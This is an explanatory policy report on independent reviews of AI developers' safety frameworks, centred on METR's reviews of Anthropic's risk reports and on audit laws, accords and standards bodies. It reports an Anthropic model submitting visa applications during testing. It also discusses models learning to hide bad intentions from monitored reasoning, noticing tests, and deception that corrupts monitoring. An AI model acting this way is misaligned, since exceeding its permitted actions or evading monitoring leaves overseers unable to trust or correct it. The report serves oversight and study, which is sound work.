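The question about written reasoning had the biggest effect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic looks for misbehaviour partly by monitoring it. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. Anthropic first told METR that any such pressure from training had been negligible, but when METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that it might not have been. Anthropic revised parts of the report, and later published information about how it had dealt with the problem in Opus 4 and two newer models. Testing the finished model probably wouldn't have led to this correction.

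Anthropic also fixed other problems. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. The difference is not an exact count of the issues Anthropic fixed, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic had also dealt with points that METR raised in conversation. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some public information about how it had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between models.

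METR and Anthropic still disagreed on one point. METR thought Opus 4 might be able to reason about simple misaligned aims "instinctively", without writing anything down, and might recognise when someone was testing it. Either would make Anthropic's evidence weaker than it looked. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because the model wasn't capable enough to do much damage. The disagreement would matter far more with a more capable model.

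### What later reports took up

For future reports, METR recommended that Anthropic keep better records of incidents, try its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and develop tests for tasks that take tens or hundreds of hours. It also suggested removing discussions of scheming from the training data and avoiding unnecessary pressure on models' written reasoning. Anthropic had already suggested steps toward the last of these by the time METR published. It is unclear how many of the other recommendations later reports followed.

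The procedure carried over to Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report dated 11 February 2026 and then a revised version dated 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the revised version. METR also used its own evidence, including its measurement of how long a task the model could complete (METR, 2026).

METR was much less satisfied with the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, concluding in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and the lack of detail in the answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before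 fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, but METR repeated its main criticism in an updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

By August, Anthropic had moved closer to what METR recommended. It now estimated how much AI was accelerating its research, and the private version of its new risk report contained leading indicators of progress, which METR had asked for in May. No rule required Anthropic to adopt METR's recommendations, and it may have made these changes for its own reasons, since its threshold already covered acceleration.

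METR carried out all of these reviews, as well as two reviews of the August report, the first of which was fairly light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report and appeared more than nine weeks after the report came out. Relying on one reviewer lets METR notice when Anthropic repeats a mistake, but it leaves nobody else in a position to point out any blind spots METR has.

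### Had Anthropic crossed its research threshold?

METR's other review of the August report led to the most important dispute so far about a capability threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to distinguish between its models, so the company relied more on estimates of how fast its research was going. It said publicly that AI was making that research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, it was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the real figure exceeded 2.

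METR published its review on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

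The two parts of METR's finding are compatible because an early-warning threshold should come well before serious danger, so a model can be past it and still pose little risk. However, the timing was poor. METR's access began on 12 August, two days before Anthropic published the report, and its review appeared sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered.

METR published a longer study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Brinsa recounts, most of the team judged that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It gave a ratio of 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5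 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic and METR therefore hardly disagreed about the numbers. Both thought the acceleration was close to 2 and might be higher. But they had no rule for deciding whether an estimate of 1.97, with that much uncertainty, counts as crossing a threshold of 2.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the policy measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, not observe it. In Cotra's summary, AI only has to be "plausibly" the cause, and METR's evidence is more than enough to show that, since METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the increase by October. But the summary doesn't say how likely the doubling itself has to be. If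 Anthropic has to think it more likely than not, it could reasonably have said in July that it was just short of the threshold, but if a one-in-five chance is enough, it had probably crossed it. The lower probability makes more sense for an early warning, which is of little use once the doubling is certain.

The ratio also depends on which baseline is used. Suppose a company's score rose by 10 points a year on average before AI helped much, but by 12 points a year during its best sustained period. If the score now rises by 20 points a year, progress is 2 times the average but only about 1.7 times the best. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch, so METR's ratio may be too high for the policy's purposes. But AI may already have been helping somewhat in 2025, in which case the true baseline would be lower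 and the ratio higher.

A third difficulty is that overall progress speeds up only after researchers' own work has sped up much more. Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the study nor saw the unredacted version, estimates by how much. Her reasoning is easiest to follow with the earlier example, in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year and doubling the pace means an 81-fold scale-up:

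1. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27.
2. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one.
3. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think, and AI mostly saves them time. In a simple model where both matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the researchers' labour. Making it three times as fast therefore takes nine times as much labour.

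Cotra's own range is about 4 to 9 times. She raises it to perhaps 10 for October, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The model is crude, and she calls the result very uncertain. But if it is even roughly right, AI must make researchers several times faster before Anthropic reaches its threshold, which is rather late for an early warning. Cotra concludes from METR's study that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

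The ambiguity matters more because Anthropic applies the definition to itself. Its policy can require a published outside critique only for models past the research threshold. A company that puts itself at 1.97 can therefore also exempt itself from review by someone who might disagree. Anthropic let METR review the section anyway, but another company, or Anthropic under more pressure, might not. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for a review of the August report but had not.

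Anthropic could fix much of this with a paragraph that specifies the baseline period, the measure of progress, and how likely a doubling must be before it treats the threshold as crossed. An outside reviewer could then check Anthropic's conclusion about whether the threshold has been crossed.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic has mostly accepted METR's measurements but has not publicly conceded that it crossed the threshold in July. Cotra notes that a few days before METR published, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This implies that it had not yet done so. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, then wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

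The July definition was still current on 2 December, four weeks after the review. The Financial Times did report that Anthropic activated part of its safety framework in November, so METR may have influenced how the company applies its rules, but no public evidence establishes this.

On 27 November, a British parliamentary committee also asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's longer study, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She refused to provide the removed evidence, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. She did not mention the threshold, but pointed to the chief executive's proposals for legislation,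 including a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking Anthropic to supply the full study in confidence by 11 December.

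## Laws, accords and standards bodies

No rule required Anthropic to let METR review its August report, and a less willing company could have refused. Legislators have begun to make outside reviews mandatory, though mostly to check compliance. From 2028, Illinois will make large developers hire an auditor every year, but the auditor will have no formal say in what the developers' frameworks require. Outsiders have had more influence when a public body invited them to help write rules for the whole industry, as the EU did in 2024 and 2025.

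| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders do | Shape the framework, or check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Audit compliance every year | Check |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whatever the developer chooses | Neither guaranteed |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; due to take effect January 2027 | Whatever the developer chooses | Neither guaranteed |
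| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Join working groups on standards | Shape, indirectly |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted 2026 | Register before offering AI audits | Neither; it controls who may audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted 2026 | Nothing yet; the state is studying licences for auditors | Neither |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Commented on drafts; now test models | Shape while drafting, then mostly check |
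| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Assess whether internal controls work | Check |

### What Illinois will require

The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the only one of the three state laws on safety frameworks to require an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the votes on the bill as 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

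The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties start on 1 January 2028. From then, a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an auditor every year. A developer is "large" if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

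The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The Act sets no thresholds itself. It refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so Anthropic, for example, could drop the lower of its two weapons thresholds and still cover the subject.

The auditor examines compliance with this part of the Act. Because the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the auditor has to check both that the framework covers the ten subjects and that the company followed it. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It may include recommendations, but the Act mentions only those on improving "policies and processes for ensuring compliance".

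The auditor's report under the Act has an obvious place for a finding that a company tested a model two months late, but not for the auditor's view that the company set its threshold too high. The Act lists what the report must contain without forbidding anything else, so an auditor could add an opinion on whether the framework is adequate. The company would probably have to agree to this, though, because it hires the auditor and negotiates the scope of the work.

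An ambitious auditor could still influence the text. Nvidia's 2025 document had no capability thresholds, and if the Act applied to Nvidia, an auditor would have to report that gap. Advice to make a vague promise specific enough to check would also count as advice about ensuring compliance. The assessment of internal controls must cover whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. If the auditor reports that the safety officer can't delay a release, the company will be under some pressure to change its decision rules.

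The Act requires developers to describe thresholds for identifying models that could pose a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. If a model below a company's threshold could do that much harm, an auditor could also report a failure to comply, on the grounds that the threshold misses models it is meant to identify. The company would answer that the Act only requires it to describe its approach, and the wording probably supports the company.

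Illinois does well on two of the four conditions for meaningful input, knowledge and visibility. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, although the company can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the whole report. It must also describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can. Even the most demanding package that Homewood and colleagues proposed has the company publish only a summary. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. State officials can ask for access, but the company may redact their copy too.

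The Act is weakest on when outsiders see framework changes and whether developers must respond to auditors. A developer can change its framework at any time and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text with a justification. It doesn't have to show anyone a draft first. It must publish the auditor's report but doesn't have to answer the recommendations in it. A one-sentence amendment could require the developer to publish a written reply with the report. The state's emergency management agency, which must report every January from 2029 and can recommend changes to the Act, could propose this in its first report.

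A larger problem is that a company can make an audit against its own promises easier to pass by promising less. The Act partly guards against this by making developers publicly justify changes to their frameworks and by banning materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company can still publish a short, honest and undemanding framework under both rules.

### California, New York and Virginia

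California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the model for much of the Illinois text. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the California law. AI is changing too fast for legislators to know which safety practices to require, so the law lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it lets developers decide what their frameworks contain and leaves verification mainly to officials, with no guaranteed role for private auditors.

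Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Legislators have since amended it, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027, when a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services is to oversee developers. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law firm Latham & Watkins finds the same basic duties in all three states: adopt a framework, publish transparency reports, report serious incidents and file disclosure statements. Another law firm, Cooley, describes the Illinois audit as a move away from relying only on documents that developers write about themselves (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

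Under SB 53, as in Illinois, a developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. It can report that it does little of this, but a developer that invites outsiders to criticise a draft threshold can say so in its framework and get some credit with readers.

California's newer law, SB 813, comes closer to giving outsiders a say. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says it takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency will run the scheme.

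Descriptions of the scheme differ on what kind of standards the working groups would help to set. Before the bill passed, McNerney's office wrote that the groups would collect stakeholders' input on "the identification of AI safety standards". *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on the California bills, describes their task as setting standards and procedures for the verification organisations. A safety standard could specify what a good capability threshold looks like, and an auditor who helped to write it would influence the content of frameworks. A standard for auditors might cover only their qualifications and methods. The working groups may well do some of both, but evaluators who join them should find out early how far they can address the content of frameworks. Developers do not have to follow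 the resulting standards in either case.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and bans anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition. The registry affects who will be able to advise developers on their frameworks, though it gives no one a say over them. If registration suits accounting firms better than small research groups, developers may find few registered auditors who can judge a framework's thresholds. The effect will depend largely on whether the state counts work like METR's as an audit.

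Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 requires a legislative commission on technology and science to study how the state could license independent auditors and to recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

### The EU's code of practice

Independent experts wrote three drafts of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, were able to comment before the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show its compliance some other way.

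The code's chapter on safety and security requires developers of the most capable models to adopt a framework, and it is more specific than the American laws about what the framework must contain. For example, signatories have to define tiers of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and explain how they will decide whether the risk in each is acceptable. Anyone who persuaded the drafters to change that passage changed what every signatory's framework must cover, which an auditor advising one company can't do. The developers also took part in the drafting, and had more staff to spare for it than most other participants.

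Since then, outsiders have mostly gone back to checking. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. At least once a year, signatories must also assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, but they can carry out this assessment themselves.

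The Commission's AI Office receives each new version of the framework, unredacted, within five business days of the company confirming it. This is too late for the office to comment on a draft, but the EU has powers that no auditor has. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can then tell the developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. An outside expert's findings could therefore lead the Commission to make a developer strengthen its safeguards. On the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules only from August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use its powers.

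### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is two pages long and creates no legal requirements. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
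2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

By this account, the auditor assesses controls that someone else designed and reports to the board committee, but has no role in writing standards. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and Mascellino does not mention auditors taking part. The accord describes the auditor as independent but apparently does not define the term.

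The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed several with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Stan, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to convene the board committee to review compliance.

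The month between the two dates gives an auditor limited time and influence. A company that hires its auditor on the last day of December has to announce its roadmap the same day, so it will have chosen its main controls before the auditor has read anything. Suppose the roadmap promises automated monitoring of AI agents. In January the auditor could still recommend a minimum standard for how quickly a person must review each alert. But if the auditor recommended a different control, following that advice would require the company to revise a plan it had just made public. The auditor will also need to agree terms and get access to documents, which could easily take half the month.

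The board committee is probably the auditor's best opportunity to have influence. Under the accord, the committee has to make sure that the company fixes the problems the auditor identifies, which is close to a duty to respond. But those problems are controls that don't work, so if a control meets a weak standard, management can argue that it is working as designed and there is nothing to fix. The committee's answer may also stay private. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so the first public sign of their influence, if there is one, could come well after January.

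President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration has been a little more forceful since. In October the task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

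If the task force can ask for incident reports under a voluntary accord, it can also ask each company to show its auditor the draft standards by mid-January and to answer the auditor's comments in writing. This would take the companies very little effort, and the task force would learn which of the six had hired an auditor able to comment.

### Standards that every framework must meet

An auditor that can't get one company to change its framework may still change every company's by helping to write a common standard. For example, Anthropic's research threshold lacks a baseline period and a required probability, and a standard could make every threshold based on the speed of progress specify both. METR could argue for this rule using what it had learned at Anthropic, without revealing anything confidential. If adopted, the rule would also apply to OpenAI and Google.

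Common standards also address one reason companies give for refusing good advice, which is that their competitors might not follow it. Anthropic won't commit unilaterally to its own stricter recommendations, but it could accept a burdensome safeguard more easily if its competitors had to adopt the same one.

Auditors can influence developers' frameworks through a standard only if they have a place in the group that writes it and something makes developers follow it. Illinois will put weak pressure on developers to follow standards. From 2028, a framework there must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A company might comply by publicly explaining why it rejects a particular standard, but an auditor would check whether the explanation matched its practice. There is little to incorporate yet. The Transparency Coalition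 counts only one generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, the voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and fines those who break the rules. Most brokers who deal with the public must join, and their fees fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rule changes, so its members cannot simply set the rules they want.

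*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that, by September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. This sounds narrower than FINRA, since a rule-writing body would do more than test models. But the tests would need a pass mark, which would affect companies' frameworks. If the body failed any model that gave novices a certain amount of help with a biological weapon, a company would gain nothing from setting a threshold in its framework that allowed more. Evaluators who helped choose the pass mark would in effect be setting part of every member's framework.

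Rubio-Licht also reports that Elon Musk suggested leading developers, including Chinese ones, should test each other's models before release. Competitors have the skills and equipment that many outside evaluators lack. They are less convincing as standard-setters, because each would be bound by the rules it set for the others.

Some members of Congress would have the government set safety standards instead. Liccardo, in *AI Doesn't Need a Regulator, It Needs a Referee*, proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) define the industry's best safety practices for each type of risk. A developer whose model met them would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. CAISI would raise the standard as developers improved. This would give companies a strong reason to follow the standard, but it would tie the standard to what the industry already does. If no company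 has a good test for hidden misalignment, the best practice available may still be poor. Outside evaluators could help if CAISI let them propose practices that no developer had adopted.

Two other federal proposals, neither of which is law, would give outsiders more access than authority over standards. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require developers to host embedded evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle covering transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers.

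### Amodei's principles

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his own plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The plan has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. Stanton (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

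Developers would have to assess risk whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would share sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Embedded evaluators would get "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls. The government could block a release, or even a training run, if the risk to the public was unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process.

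The power to block models would change frameworks the most. At present, a company decides how much risk is acceptable and sets its thresholds to match. Under Amodei's plan, the government would judge this for itself, and a company with looser thresholds could have its model blocked after paying to train it. A licensed tester would supply much of the evidence for the government's judgement. The tester could influence frameworks without having a vote on them, because companies would want to know in advance what it looked for.

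The plan leaves open who would define unacceptable risk and whether testers would help. If officials wrote the definition alone, testers would still be checking against a rule they had no part in writing, though it would not be the developer's. Legislators could fix this by requiring the agency to consult licensed testers on the definition and publish its response to their comments.

Anthropic has taken some steps voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving later models, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These are substantial commitments, but Anthropic chose the 14 days itself. A standard written with evaluators' help might set a different wait or make it depend on test results.

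### Would the industry control the standards?

Critics of a FINRA for AI can reasonably object that the companies would run it. They would pay for it, and they hold most of the evidence about their models and employ many of the people who understand it. They would tend to agree on standards they already meet, and might favour expensive tests, which would burden smaller competitors more. The accord already partly resembles this arrangement, since six companies are meeting to write standards for their own controls.

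Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company that defects can endanger the public even if all the others behave well. Compulsory membership in a self-regulatory body would solve that problem, but it wouldn't fix weak rules. It could make weak rules more harmful by letting every company that meets them claim official approval.

Developers already write their rules alone, so almost any shared body would reduce their control. FINRA also has protections worth copying. Its by-laws give public members more board seats than industry members, and the government approves rule changes after a public notice. An AI body could add protections for the evaluators it relied on. Anthropic has called for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around for lenient evaluators, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*,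 an article by Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. With pooled funding, evaluators could argue for a stricter standard without opposing a client who pays them.

This reply is convincing only if the government supervisor is willing to reject a weak rule, and an administration that wants companies to police themselves may not be. Without such a supervisor, the body would be much like the Frontier Model Forum with a testing programme, and outsiders would have only as much influence as its members chose to give them.

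Auditors on a standards body have their own interests too. Audit firms earn more if a standard requires more auditing, and evaluators depend on developers for access even when they take no fees. Some seats should therefore go to scientists who do neither auditing nor evaluation, and the body should publish dissenting opinions along with its rules. If METR lost a vote on a threshold, for example, readers could see what it had wanted.

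A standard can also lock in the wrong requirement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. Rules that need government approval also take time, while Anthropic changes its framework every few months. It would be sensible for standards to begin with what a framework must specify and justify, such as the baseline for a threshold, and to leave most pass marks until the tests are better. Requirements to specify and justify should still make sense after a new generation of models, but a pass mark might not.

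Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center for Democracy and Technology's AI governance lab, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants agreed measurements, a way to tell people outside the company about failed checks, mandatory fixes and a clear division of responsibilities. The accord has a version of mandatory fixes, through its board committee, and Illinois will make developers publish audit findings, but no American instrument yet combines them.

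Congress might set a common rule on thresholds. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass, and that they would need enough votes to override the veto. California's working groups don't have to wait for Congress. The law behind them takes effect on 1 January 2027, and evaluators who want a common rule could propose one to the groups first, although developers would be free to ignore it.

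## What auditors would need to see

An evaluator would need evidence that a common rule for research thresholds could work before proposing it, and AI companies hold most of that evidence. They have begun to share more of it, but their terms for this, such as "deep" or "employee-like" access, can mean very different things. It helps to distinguish access to models, documents, people and decisions, because each lets an outsider draw different conclusions about a framework.

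### Models, documents, people and decisions

The most limited access to a model is through the public interface, where an outsider uses it like any customer and can't test it separately from its safeguards. If a request for help with a weapon fails, a classifier may have blocked it, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without that classifier. Developers can therefore give evaluators a version with the safeguards switched off, or a "helpful-only" model that was never trained to refuse. Brundage and colleagues consider such versions necessary for assessing how much harm could result if the safeguards failed.

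A model's written reasoning, or reasoning trace, can help explain a result, but customers often get only a summary of it. An evaluator with the raw trace can better tell whether a model failed a test because the task was too hard or for some other reason. The deepest access is to the model's weights. With these, researchers can retrain the model to see whether a hidden ability appears, and measure its internal activity while it answers.

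The version of the model an evaluator gets also matters. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would gain from this conclusion, but the argument about timing is hard to dispute.

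Auditors would need internal documents to learn what they can't find out by testing a model. These include internal risk reports, full test results, incident logs, records of who approved a release, and plans for future training runs. An auditor can compare them with what the company published. Existing documents are usually better evidence than answers written for the auditor, because staff produced them for some other purpose. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR received existing documents, written answers, and spoken answers from key employees.

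Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as whether engineers thought a threshold would ever stop a release. How much they reveal depends on who chooses the interviewees and who else is in the room. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed it in September 2026.

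Access to decisions means seeing a proposal while the company can still change it. An auditor who reads the minutes a month later may discover that the company set a threshold on weak evidence, but by then the threshold is in force. Seeing proposals early is the most useful kind of access for anyone who wants to influence a framework, and outsiders seem to have the least of it. For example, an evaluator who had seen a draft of Anthropic's July amendment to its research threshold could have asked how likely a doubling of progress had to be before it counted. The open letter's proposal to give evaluators prompt and unfiltered contact with company boards would help a little, since Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's framework.

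### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which link how much confidence an audit can give to how much access the auditors have. Each level adds to the access given at the level before it.

| Level | Access required | Example of a claim it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks of testing through an interface, with several versions of the model, reasoning traces and the option to turn safety classifiers off; an organisation chart and written statements from the company | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
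| 2: moderate | Months of work, with more technical detail from the models; safety cases, release decisions, past incidents and computing records; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Systems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Years of work, with the weights of all models, continuous monitoring, internal messages about safety, and authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
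| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several independently chosen teams, with tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; compromised hardware suppliers |

The first two levels differ mainly in how much the auditor trusts what the company says. A level 1 auditor relies heavily on formal statements by company staff, which is why the example claim is so narrow. A level 2 auditor gathers direct evidence but checks only a sample, and assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor. A level 4 auditor assumes that the company may be cheating and may have ample resources to do it. Brundage and colleagues took that standard from arms control, and think that an agreement on AI between the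 United States and China might need it.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 costs $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 cost several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought that level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

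Readers can also use the level to judge how broadly a finding applies. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone judges a whole system or company by one part of it. An auditor who has tested one model for three weeks hasn't shown that the developer handles risk well, and the finding may be out of date within weeks if the company changes the model or its safeguards. The paper recommends that audit conclusions list the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

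The levels grade confidence in an audit's conclusions, and good advice requires somewhat different access. An outsider can point out ambiguous wording with no private access. A level 4 audit could prove that a company kept to its limit on computing power without showing whether the limit was in the right place. For advice on a framework, the step from level 1 to level 2 is probably the most valuable, because the auditor starts to see past incidents and release decisions and can tell where the rules made no difference. Much of the extra access above level 2 guards against deception, which matters a great deal for a compliance review but less for a company that wants the advice.

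### What an outsider could say about one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up research is a good case for comparing what each kind of access adds, because outsiders with different amounts of access have already examined it. The threshold covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, as well as a doubling in the pace of progress.

| What the outsider has | What they could say about whether Anthropic has crossed it | What they could say about the clause |
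|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | Anthropic put the acceleration below 2 in August; they can quote this but not check it | It names no baseline period and no required probability |
| Access to the model | An early Claude Mythos could do tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time, which bears on replacing staff but hardly on the company's pace | Whether existing tests are still hard enough to show that a model can replace researchers |
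| The internal risk report | Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and one indicator implied 1.97, so it had plausibly crossed | It needs a rule for estimates this close to the line |
| Employee-like access | Progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and AI probably caused most of the recent increase | It has to specify which measure counts, because the choice can change the answer |

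The first row holds up better for questions of wording than for questions of fact. Cotra concluded from public documents that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but one of those documents was METR's report on its own private access. Before November, readers had little except Anthropic's own statement.

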